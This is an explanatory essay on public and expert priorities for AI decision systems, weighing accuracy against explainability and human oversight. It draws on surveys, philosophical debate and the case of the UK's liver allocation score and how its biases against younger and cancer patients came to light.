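# Public and expert priorities for AI decision systems: accuracy, consistency, explainability and human oversight

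## The properties in dispute and how preferences about them are measured

AI decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people, or advise those who make them, usually based on patterns in many earlier cases. Hospitals use them to diagnose patients and match them with donor organs, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers use them to shortlist applicants. Companies, governments and professional bodies have published at least two hundred sets of ethics guidelines for AI, and legislators have turned some of that guidance into law, as in the European Union's AI Act, which has articles on human oversight and accuracy. The guidelines strongly emphasize explanation, while some surveys suggest that laypeople, meaning people without professional expertise in AI, ethics or the field of the decision, care more about whether the system gets the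 answer right. Whether these organizations and laypeople really disagree depends partly on what they mean by a few terms and partly on how researchers word their questions.

### Five properties in one decision

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to decide which patients to refer for heart tests. The program calculates a risk score from each patient's age, weight, smoking history and general health, and flags everyone above a cut-off. A 58-year-old woman comes in short of breath, and the program does not flag her.

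Accuracy is how often the program's decisions are right, measured against a stated outcome, here whether the patient turns out to have heart disease. The choice of outcome matters. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that arrest records reflect surveillance as well as offending, and that employee ratings reflect managers' habits as well as employees' work. A program can match such records closely without measuring dangerousness or competence. The clinic has the same problem if doctors have tended to miss heart disease in some patients. The records then list those patients as healthy, so a program that also misses their disease looks accurate.

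Consistency means treating cases with the same relevant features in the same way. Two patients with the same readings should get the same answer, even if one comes on Monday morning and the other late on Friday. A program with a fixed rule does this more easily than a tired physician, but it may give the same wrong answer each time.

Impartiality means that factors that ought to carry no weight, such as a patient's wealth or acquaintance with the doctor, do not affect the result. A perfectly consistent rule can still raise doubts about its impartiality. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) built screening models from 442,067 people's answers to an American health survey. With the same cut-off for everyone, their main model identified 89.0 percent of the men and 75.4 percent of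 the women who had had a heart attack. Removing sex from the model only narrowed the gap to about four percentage points, because other answers carried much of the same information.

Explainability is how far a person can learn why a system reached its decision. One way to provide it is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, like a scorecard that adds points for age and smoking. The alternative is to use a black box, whose path from input to output people cannot follow, and have a second program explain its decisions afterwards. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) caution in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that these post-hoc explanations only approximate the model and may not reflect how it arrived at its output.

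Human oversight, finally, means that a person monitors the system and can correct, reject or stop its decisions. If the physician refers the woman anyway, that is an override. Oversight and explainability often appear together in policy documents, but neither requires the other. A physician can override a system whose reasoning is hidden because the patient looks ill, and a clinic can use a fully understandable scorecard without having a physician review its decisions.

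### What the count of guidelines can show

The usual evidence for experts' priorities is a review of 84 AI guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), which sorted their contents under eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Accuracy is not among the eleven. Evidence for the public's priorities comes from surveys such as the one by Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), which found that people value interpretability in AI but prioritize accuracy.

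The count is weak evidence for the apparent split between experts and everyone else. It records mentions, so a guideline that lists transparency among a dozen principles counts the same as one that ranks it first. The transparency category is also broad. Jobin and colleagues included "communication" and "disclosure" in it along with explainability, so a document may qualify just by asking companies to disclose that they use AI. They put consistency, which experts supposedly neglect, under justice and fairness.

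Accuracy is probably absent partly because of the coding scheme. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, sorted 200 documents under seventeen principles, one of which combined reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness. This principle is closer to accuracy, but not identical to it, and appeared in 78 percent of the documents. They also cite an earlier count of 36 documents, in which 69 percent called for human control of technology. The shared wording reflects only limited agreement. A report for the Council of Europe (2020) extended the collection to 116 documents and found no principle common to all of them, and sharp disagreement over what anyone should do in practice.

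### Four kinds of expert

The term "experts" lumps together at least four groups: ethicists, AI practitioners who build the systems, lawyers and regulators who write and enforce the rules, and the physicians, judges or recruiters who use the systems at work. Ethicists wrote fewer of the AI ethics guidelines than might be expected. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, companies issued 19 and government agencies 18, while academic and research institutions issued nine and professional associations and scientific societies issued seven.

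Priorities also differ by type of issuer. Corrêa and colleagues found that governments most often called for transparency (89.5 percent of their documents), companies for reliability (87.5 percent) and civil-society organisations for fairness (88.2 percent). The order is different in academic writing on medical AI. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review of 673 studies, found that 333 discussed inclusiveness and equity in depth and 304 discussed transparency and explainability in depth.

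Even where all four groups ask for explanations, they may want different things. A practitioner needs an explanation to find faults in the program, and a regulator needs one to audit it. A physician wants reasons to rely on the output or ignore it, and a patient wants grounds for an appeal. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, complained that researchers had developed most explanation methods without a clear use or user in mind. Anyone citing a finding about "experts" should therefore specify which experts, because a survey of computer scientists is poor evidence of what bioethicists or surgeons think.

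### Why explanation might cost accuracy

People need to rank these properties only if a system can't have all of them in full. Accuracy and explainability may conflict because a model people can follow has to be simple, and the world it predicts may not be. Nussberger and colleagues contrast a formula that predicts a health outcome from age, weight and gender with a deep-learning system that draws on interactions among hundreds of variables. Anyone can understand the formula, but no one can keep all those interactions in mind. If some of them affect health, a model that leaves them out will make mistakes that the larger one avoids.

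Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital must choose between two systems for screening 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have the disease.

| | Black box | Interpretable model | Cost of choosing the interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases among 1,000 ill patients | 100 | 150 | 50 more |
| False alarms among 9,000 healthy patients | 450 | 540 | 90 more |
| All errors | 550 | 690 | 140 more |
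| Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.1% | 1.4 points lower |

The difference of 1.4 percentage points means that the interpretable model gives 140 more people a wrong result than the black box does, including 50 ill patients whom the hospital sends home. Physicians who can follow the interpretable model might notice some of its errors, but they would have to catch 140 more than they would with the black box for the totals to be equal. Whether explanations help people catch errors at all is an empirical question. The totals also give equal weight to missed cases and false alarms, which few patients would accept.

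In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a genuine trade-off. It must be impossible to satisfy both aims at once, and the choice must be hard, with each option better in some respect. The invented hospital meets both conditions, but in many real hospitals it may be possible to satisfy both aims.

### Whether the conflict is real

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models instead of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Her supporters say that such models seldom lose much accuracy.

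Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested the claim on two datasets of the kind that public offices hold. They used 1,044 Portuguese school records to predict which pupils would fail, and records of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, to predict which would sell above a set price. In both, the best black box beat the best interpretable model by less than one percentage point on overall accuracy. The type of interpretable model mattered more. For the pupils, a decision tree was right 82 percent of the time and a logistic regression 88 percent. The researchers then applied a stricter measure, the share of cases at the top of a model's ranked list that belonged there. This matters to tax assessors because they can inspect only a quarter of the houses. The two kinds of model still tied for pupils, but for houses the black box scored 85 percent and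 the best interpretable model 78, so whether there was a gap depended on how the office meant to use the list.

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the simple models any better, which both sides of the dispute had assumed. They asked people who worked in education and in real estate to predict a model's output and to name its most important feature. On average, participants did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Many of those shown a decision tree simply named the feature at the top of the diagram. The result is limited evidence against Rudin's side, because participants who saw a black box also received a summary of which features mattered most, and the wording of the second task misled some participants. Still, it suggests that people do not always understand a model that is simple enough to follow.

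More recent work narrows the gap further for data that fit in a table. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten kinds of model on their heart-attack data. They measured the chance that a model scores a person who has had a heart attack above one who has not, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best black box reached 0.844. An explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, reached 0.843. Removing two questions that people could answer "yes" to only after doctors had begun to suspect heart trouble lowered every model's score by about 0.05, some fifty times the difference between those two models. "Transparency cost nothing measurable," they conclude, though the models were identifying past heart attacks from survey data rather than predicting future ones.

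Other comparisons mostly agree. Billa and colleagues read *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) as strong evidence against the supposed conflict between performance and interpretability. In Billa and colleagues' own tests on 216 real datasets, no interpretable method was reliably best at sorting cases into two classes, and the characteristics of the data did not predict which method would do best, so a hospital would have to try several. For tasks that predict a quantity, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranked the explainable boosting machine above XGBoost, a widely used black box, but still some way behind other opaque models.

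Image systems often lose accuracy when they must first describe a picture in terms of named concepts and then decide from those concepts alone, according to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026). Some systems that seemed to avoid this loss were not really relying on the concepts. Models of one common design still scored above 85 percent on a standard test after the researchers replaced the concepts with random strings of letters or vocabulary from Roman law, so the concepts had explained nothing. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) measures the loss in one small field, the grading of pain from the faces of sheep. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the score fell from 0.609 to 0.524 when the decision had to pass through named facial signs. In medical imaging, according to *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), several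 studies report interpretable models that match black boxes but are more complicated to design and train. Explicit explanations, which point to a part of the scan or to a similar case, appeared in 17 of the 22 studies on classifying scans but in only 9 of the 52 on other tasks, and in none of the 27 on outlining organs or tumours.

So the conflict looks weak or absent for many risk scores built from tables of facts about a person, but it persists for scans and photographs. Grote and Buchholz go further and argue that developers can often settle the matter with evidence, without weighing moral values, once they have specified where a system will be used and for what. That seems right where the two models perform equally well, but evidence alone would not settle what the invented hospital should do about its 50 missed cases.

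### Ways of asking people what they want

Researchers have several methods for finding out how people weigh these properties, and the two invented systems show how the methods differ.

In a rating question, people judge how important one property is without having to give up any of another. Nussberger and colleagues asked how important it was that a system be explainable "even if it performs accurately". Because the system is described as already accurate, a high rating doesn't show how much accuracy a person would give up for explainability. To measure that, they used separate trade-off questions, in which more of one property means less of another.

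Some surveys ask respondents to divide a fixed number of points, say 100, among accuracy, consistency, explainability and other properties, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Respondents are not told how much of each property a point represents.

With a trade-off slider, respondents move a marker along a line, and each step towards fuller explanation lowers accuracy by a stated amount. The researcher chooses this amount, which can affect the answers, since someone who would accept losing 1.4 points of accuracy might refuse to lose ten.

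In a conjoint survey, people choose between options that differ in several properties at once. One system might be right 94 percent of the time, with a physician's review but no explanation, while another is right 90 percent of the time, with an explanation but no review. Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much weight people give each property. The estimate depends on the range of values shown. Accuracy will seem to matter little if it varies only between 93 and 95 percent, but it may outweigh everything else if it varies between 70 and 95 percent.

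A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears witnesses, deliberates for several days and votes. Its members learn far more about the question than survey respondents do, but there are few of them, and the results depend heavily on who the witnesses are.

One person could answer in all these ways without contradiction. She might call both accuracy and explainability extremely important, give accuracy 60 points and explainability 40, and then choose the black box outright when told that the explainable system would miss 50 more cases of disease. Headlines saying that the public "wants explanations" and that it "puts accuracy first" could both describe her. Trade-off questions also assume a loss of accuracy that developers may be able to avoid in many systems based on tabular data. The answers show what people would sacrifice if they had to, but before relying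 on them, a regulator would need to establish that the system in question requires the sacrifice.

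## Allocating donor livers: what laypeople ranked first and how ethicists answer

Donor livers are scarce, and people with end-stage liver disease have no other treatment, so giving one patient a liver means passing over others. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United Kingdom what they wanted from the person or AI making that choice. Respondents ranked accuracy first and explainability fourth out of five. Some ethicists think explanation matters far too much to rank fourth. Others had argued for an order close to the respondents' years before the study.

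### What 172 people wanted from a decision-maker

The respondents read definitions of five characteristics and divided 100 points among them. On average, they gave the most points to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability (roughly, explainability) and empathy. The order was the same when the researchers counted how many people put each characteristic first or last. The question was about any decision-maker, so the answers apply to a committee of surgeons as much as to a computer.

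Accuracy is harder to define for allocating livers than for diagnosing heart disease. A hospital can eventually find out whether a patient had heart disease, but no later test can show who should have received a liver. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues use "accuracy" both for making correct predictions, such as how long a patient will survive, and for applying a rule faithfully. If a guideline gives urgency 70 percent of the weight and predicted survival 30 percent, a committee may gradually give survival more weight without noticing, while a program will keep to the guideline. Neither kind of accuracy shows whether the guideline's weights are right.

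Most respondents thought that urgency, the chance of survival, the years of life gained and younger age should raise a patient's priority. Most also thought that gender, past crime and social disadvantage should make no difference. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that a transplant committee would apply these factors and told the rest that an AI would. The two groups' answers hardly differed.

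Most respondents expected AI to be more consistent (89 percent) and less biased (82 percent) than humans, and they valued both qualities. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues take this as implicit support for AI as the decision-maker. But when asked directly, fewer respondents found AI acceptable for allocating livers (69.2 percent) than for medicine in general (84.3 percent). Expecting AI to be more consistent did not predict who found it acceptable, perhaps because too few respondents expected otherwise to allow a good comparison.

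The strongest predictor was whether a respondent thought AI would dehumanise healthcare, as 61.6 percent did. This is odd, because respondents had ranked empathy last. Perhaps they disliked the idea of being treated as a set of numbers, even if they did not need the decision-maker to be kind. That would fit with the 73.3 percent who thought AI was less likely than humans to consider the nuances of each case.

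That worry would also explain why they wanted human oversight. Among them, 87.2 percent agreed, at least somewhat, that a transplant committee should be able to override the AI. Unlike the points question, this one did not mention a trade-off. But a committee that overrides the ranking for one patient and not for another just like her makes allocation less consistent. Overrides may also reduce accuracy, if they introduce more errors than they correct.

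For this pilot survey, the researchers recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies, and excluded 28 who failed attention checks. They put the margin of error at seven percentage points. They chose the five characteristics themselves, and they acknowledge that a different list, which might have included accountability or a right of appeal, could have led to a different conclusion. They also asked how acceptable AI was without mentioning the human alternative, because several earlier studies had found that people prefer a human when all else is equal. They concede that omitting the comparison may have produced more favourable answers. Most respondents were probably giving a first reaction to an unfamiliar subject, although British citizens' juries that heard evidence about matching kidneys to patients tended towards similar views.

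In the survey, 10.5 percent of respondents said they would be less likely to donate their own organs if AI allocated livers. The researchers did not establish whether these people would have donated otherwise, but they point out that a fall in donations of that size would be serious.

### The case for accuracy without explanation

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues found the low rank of interpretability interesting because ethicists discuss it so often. Ethicists disagree about whether it is necessary, so the survey's respondents sided with some ethicists against others. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sorts the philosophical literature into two camps. London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma hold that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation, even when the stakes are high. Vredenburgh, Lazar and others hold that the people affected have a claim to reasons, even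 if giving reasons would not improve the results.

The philosopher Alex John London set out the case for accuracy in 2019. He observed that doctors already use treatments they cannot explain if there is evidence that the treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although how it works remains uncertain. He argued that a less accurate model harms patients because some diseases go undiagnosed and other people have unnecessary tests. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that they bring benefits that make up for their extra errors.

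London's conclusion is narrower than that phrase suggests. He was writing about areas of medicine where doctors do not understand the underlying causes, and he allowed for simpler models with proven compensating benefits. His argument also does not apply where the simpler model is just as accurate, which is often the case for risk scores built from tables of medical data.

The comparison with aspirin fits diagnosis better than allocation. Someone with a headache can judge whether the tablet helped and refuse it next time, but a patient ranked fortieth for a liver by a formula can do neither. A trial might show that the formula saves more lives than the old method, but that wouldn't address the patient's objection, which may be that the formula weighs the wrong things.

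Some also argue that critics hold AI to a standard that doctors do not meet. Zerilli and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that people are often mistaken about their motives and make up reasons afterwards. Hospitals rely on surgeons whose explanations may be rationalisations, so rejecting a program because it is opaque seems inconsistent.

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) accept that such comparisons count heavily against banning opaque systems altogether, but deny that they count against preferring interpretable ones. Buijsman replies that other people can evaluate even an imperfect explanation. Suppose a surgeon passes over a patient, saying that the patient's heart is too weak for the operation. The surgeon may have had another motive, but a cardiologist can still check the heart, whereas a score alone gives the cardiologist no claim to check.

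The double-standard charge is especially weak in transplant medicine. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues note that transplant authorities generally publish their allocation policies even where humans make the decisions, so asking the operators of an AI system to publish its criteria and weights holds them to the existing standard. The charge is stronger when operators are asked to explain every step of every calculation, since no committee could do that for its own reasoning.

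Defenders of opaque systems also answer the worry about hidden discrimination. Krishnan argued in 2020 that an auditor can detect bias by comparing how a system treats different groups, without knowing how it works inside. Durán and Jongsma call a system reliable only if it does well on tests and its outputs make sense in light of what experts know. Buijsman gives the example of a program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would fail their standard, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

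### What scarcity and good outcomes might require

In *"Just" accuracy?* (2022), Rueda and colleagues responded that procedural fairness, the fairness of how a decision is made, requires explainability when AI allocates scarce medical resources. Their argument starts from the fact that when there are too few livers, some patients with good claims will not get one. If fairness requires giving those patients reasons they can examine and dispute, and an opaque system produces only a ranking, then using that system is unfair to them however accurate it is.

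Defenders of accuracy would deny that a procedure must provide reasons to be fair. Buijsman reads them as implicitly relying on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that an imperfect procedure, such as a criminal trial, is just if it reaches the right result often enough. On that view, a ranking that usually picks the right patient is fair to the other patients too. Vredenburgh holds instead that people have a right to speak up for themselves under the rules that govern them. They need to know the rules in advance to plan, and they need reasons afterwards to get mistakes corrected. For example, a liver patient who learns that her low rank came from an outdated blood test can ask for a new test.

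It is less clear how much explanation this right requires. A health service could publish a system's aim, data and error rates without explaining its inner workings, and patient groups could then object to the system as a whole. But a particular patient still would not know why she ranked below someone else.

The survey cannot establish whether patients who are denied a liver are owed reasons. A respondent could rank interpretability low among the qualities of a decision-maker and still think they are. And if patients do have a claim to reasons, a majority preference for accuracy does not remove it.

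Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretability on the grounds of benefit to patients rather than fairness. A prediction helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it properly, and experts often reject advice from systems that seem opaque to them. A less accurate system that doctors use well may therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. Hatherley and colleagues do not think developers can solve the problem by adding post-hoc explanations, because a doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis learns little from seeing part of the scan highlighted.

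They add that even if doctors' preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, designers have a reason to accommodate it as long as it is widespread. That is sensible advice for a company that wants hospitals to use its product, but a poor basis for a legal requirement. Such a requirement would let doctors' reluctance determine what patients get, when training the doctors might work better. The argument is also weaker for organ allocation than for diagnosis, because a doctor can disregard a program's diagnosis but cannot simply disregard a national ranking.

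Buijsman extends the outcome-based argument to what the whole institution does with a program's output. Staff may follow bad advice or ignore good advice, patients may contest decisions, and managers may investigate errors to prevent them from recurring. If explanations improve these activities, someone who cares only about results should want them too. But there is little evidence that they do. Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments standard explanation methods improved people's performance little or not at all, and suggests that this is because the methods failed to make the systems understandable. A few studies with explanations designed for a particular task had better results. He also grants that if an opaque system still produced better outcomes with all of this counted, the outcome-based argument would not be a reason to reject it.

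Buijsman proposes making the final decision explainable even if the system is not. He describes a health insurer that lets a program approve claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who decide without the program's help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can then get reasons from a person. This approach seems hard to apply to livers. The insurer can approve one claim without rejecting another, but a program that offers a liver to one patient in effect refuses it to everyone else on the list, without an employee having considered their cases.

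### How the Transplant Benefit Score ranks patients

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has allocated many of its donor livers through a national waiting list, using a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. On its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page, NHS Blood and Transplant lists the new scheme's expected benefits as more years of life from the donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

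Patients on a "super-urgent" list receive the first offers. If there are no such patients, a computer scores the others using 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the difference between a patient's estimated survival over five years with a transplant and their estimated survival on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if the patient or the surgeons decline, it goes to the next. About a tenth of the livers that reach this stage are randomly assigned to a separate group of patients with less typical conditions.

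The formula is an imperfect test of arguments about black boxes because it uses regression, a long-established statistical method, and a statistician can read its equations. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues nevertheless call it more of a black box than the formula it replaced, because doctors and patients cannot work through 28 variables in their heads.

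The most important feature of the score is that it counts only the next five years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a liver would suit either of two patients.

| | Patient aged 28 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years alive out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Expected years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Gain that the score counts | 0.8 | 3.0 |
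| Gain over the patient's whole life | 29 | 11 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain 18 more years from it. The figure of 4.5 years is realistic, since Narayanan and colleagues report that expected survival after a transplant, capped at five years, is close to that for most groups of patients. This capped estimate therefore hardly affects the ranking, which depends mainly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant. The developers chose a five-year cap because they already had the data for it.

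### Which patients lost out

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, no matter how ill they were. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift of donor livers from younger to older patients after the score was introduced.

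They also note that death rates became equal across the age range, which a supporter of the scheme could call fair in the sense that nobody faces a greater risk of death because of age. The scheme did badly by another standard of fairness, giving livers to those who would gain the most years, which was also one of its own aims. Most respondents to the 2023 survey wanted urgency, years gained and younger age all to count, but the formula is based mainly on urgency, with little weight on the other two.

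The score also disadvantaged patients with liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2023 that its formula predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival on the list reduces the estimated benefit of a transplant and so lowers the score. In its first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, the score rarely directed livers to patients with cancer. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues defended the score in the same journal in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023), citing lower mortality on the waiting list.

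It is hard to say whether the score itself saved lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new system has saved more lives than the old one, but they suspect the gain came from better estimates of urgency or from the move to a national list. The gain is also not obvious in the yearly figures. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that in the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent in the years since. Survival a year after the operation has not changed significantly.

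### How the faults came to light

The *Financial Times* report centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she found out by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. No doctor could override the score, and she had no way to appeal. She eventually discovered how strongly the formula worked against people her age by using an online calculator. The calculator came from a team led by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had helped write the criticism in *The Lancet*.

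Meredith's case supports the ethicists who say that patients need reasons, since she could not dispute her place on the list until she knew what had put her there. But it also supports Krishnan's point that people can detect unfair treatment without looking inside a system, because she only needed to see what score the equations produced for a patient like her.

The cancer problem was found in a similar way. By November 2019 the committee that monitors the scheme had raised concern about the number of offers going to patients with liver cancer. Reading the equations would not have helped much, because the formula has separate models for patients with and without cancer, and each may look reasonable alone. The fault appears only when someone runs otherwise identical patients through both models and compares the results. Rudin's advice to use interpretable models would not have prevented the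 fault, because the developers had already followed it.

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group identified the fault that later harmed younger patients. It warned through official channels that a five-year limit would understate what younger people stood to gain. The group could see this from a plain statement of what the score would measure, without a technical explanation. Even so, it could not get the limit changed, and the developers kept it again when they revised the formula in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why, but suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect was.

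London's argument does not protect against this kind of mistake, because more accurate five-year predictions would have put the 62-year-old ahead of the 28-year-old more reliably. Durán and Jongsma's stricter idea of reliability would have helped more, at least with the cancer problem, since any liver specialist would doubt a formula that made cancer look like an advantage.

### What has changed since

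NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022 to try to correct the bias against cancer patients. When its statisticians had first tried to update the formula, they got unexpected results, which led them to examine which years' patients the formula used as its baseline. In May 2023 the organisation also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, which had been a factor in the models for people without cancer.

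A formal review of the whole scheme followed, and British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), submitted by several patient groups, asked for independent experts to review the calculation, for the calculation to be published in a form patients could understand, and for a review of how it weighs age. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties.

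The review committee's draft recommendations of September 2025 largely met these requests. According to PSC Support's *NLOS* statement, the committee wanted a simpler score based on need that would no longer use unadjusted age and could take account of quality of life. It also recommended creating a tool for calculating scores and introducing appeals immediately.

Some of these aims conflict. Adding quality of life makes a score more complicated, and the committee acknowledged that nobody has yet validated a way to measure it for this purpose. The choice of measure could also determine who benefits. PSC Support wants the score to account for how badly people suffer while they wait. Other health bodies count "quality-adjusted" years of life, and Narayanan and colleagues warn that this can lower the priority of disabled people.

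Doctors already have some discretion outside the formula. Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped go to transplant centres rather than to named patients, and they made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first ninety months. PSC Support calls this arrangement a lifeline for some of its members because it lets doctors help patients whom the score disadvantages. It wants the arrangement to stay until a new system has proved fair. Officials can also make exceptions for whole groups. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Registration process for non-standard liver indication requests* (2026) allows extra points for certain patients, including children whose priority officials have formally agreed.

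In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation of its recommendations. Rowe had co-written both critical studies by Attia and colleagues. Patients have reason to watch how quickly the recommendations are implemented, since PSC Support complained that some changes agreed under the existing scheme had still not been made after more than five years.

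PSC Support also argued that appeals cannot work unless patients can see and understand their scores. If so, the survey's respondents may have wanted more explanation than their fourth-place ranking of interpretability suggests. 87.2 percent of them wanted a committee that could override the AI, and a patient who asks such a committee to reconsider her case has to know what she is disputing.

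## Seven experiments on trading explanation for accuracy

Respondents to the liver survey considered one decision and divided points among five qualities. Nussberger and colleagues covered many more uses of AI in seven studies, with 2,475 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. In five of the studies, people rated how important explanation was. In the other two, different people weighed explanation against accuracy, and on average they leaned towards accuracy.

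### Explanation rated by itself

In the first study, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI, from medical treatment to organising photographs. The researchers told them that an AI is explainable if its decisions can be put in non-technical terms. Participants then rated how important it was for the AI to be explainable, assuming it was accurate, from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important"). The median rating was 4, where 3 meant "moderately important". At least three-quarters of participants gave parole reviews the maximum rating, while the median was 3 for political news reporting and 2 for organising photographs.

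Half the participants read that the AI made the decision, and the other half read that it advised a person who did. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. People apparently want explanations just as much when a human makes the final decision, so they do not seem to regard human oversight as a substitute for explanations.

Two larger studies, one American and one British, used samples that matched the national population by age, sex and ethnicity, and replaced "explainable" with "understandable". The average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68. In both countries, high-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones, and uses that allocated something scarce scored about 0.6 points above the rest. The effects of stakes and scarcity were hard to separate because none of the low-stakes uses on the list allocated something scarce.

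The fourth study therefore varied stakes and scarcity independently. Its 84 participants considered AI systems that allocated vaccines, directed rescuers after a hurricane, reviewed insurance claims, hired staff and assigned seats to standby passengers. Each scenario had four versions, so in the vaccine scenario the flu was either mild or deadly and the vaccine either plentiful or scarce. High stakes raised the importance of explanation by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49, and neither effect depended on the other.

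All these participants had assumed the AI was accurate. In the fifth study, 261 Americans rated, for each decision, four systems that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. They rated explanation as slightly less important for the more accurate systems, but its average rating never fell below 3.72.

### Explanation weighed against accuracy

The last two studies used a trade-off slider. One end represented an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other an AI that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". Participants moved a marker from the middle towards the AI they preferred for each of the same five decisions. Negative scores meant a preference for accuracy, and the average was -0.36 among 112 participants in the first of these studies and -0.32 among 1,344 in the second.

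The article describes the ends of the slider in words but not numbers, so the averages mean little by themselves. But its test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, which puts the average answer about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle. If the answers followed a bell curve, roughly six in ten would have favoured accuracy and four in ten explanation. The claim in the article's title that the public "prioritize accuracy" is true of the average but leaves out this large minority.

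People favoured accuracy slightly more strongly when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made explanation seem more important in the earlier studies. Nussberger and colleagues put the effect of stakes at 0.12 standard deviations in the first slider study, where each participant saw all four versions of a decision, and at 0.06 in the second, where each saw only one. The effects of scarcity were 0.09 and 0.03. The raw shifts for stakes, 0.42 and 0.28 points, suggest somewhat larger but still small effects. In a further experiment that did not mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect of scarcity was no longer significant. These differences depend so much on presentation that they would be a poor basis for a rule about high-stakes systems.

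### How both results can be true

One person can give both answers because ratings and trade-offs measure different things, though Nussberger and colleagues call these attitudes "capricious". Suppose someone rates accuracy 3.5 and explanation 3 for standby seats, and rates them 5 and 4 for hurricane rescue. She rates explanation a point higher for the rescue, but she would also move the slider further towards accuracy, because the gap between her two ratings has grown from half a point to a full point.

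The seven studies cannot confirm this account, because they did not measure the importance of accuracy by itself. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Position*, where they argue that developers should build AI that reasons as its users do. They surveyed 150 Americans, who rated how far various qualities would increase their trust in an AI, on a scale from 0 to 5. Participants rated accuracy 0.65 points higher in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones, and a clear explanation 0.80 points higher. Both therefore become more important as the stakes rise, as the account requires. But accuracy's lead over explanation did not grow, perhaps because accuracy was already rated close to the top of the scale.

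People may also want explanations partly to check whether a system is accurate. The slider removes that reason, because the researchers stipulate how accurate each system is. Outside an experiment, people often have to trust someone else's claim about accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues recall a hospital that gave Covid-19 vaccines to administrators before frontline staff. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. A staff member who would choose accuracy on the slider might still have wanted to see that formula.

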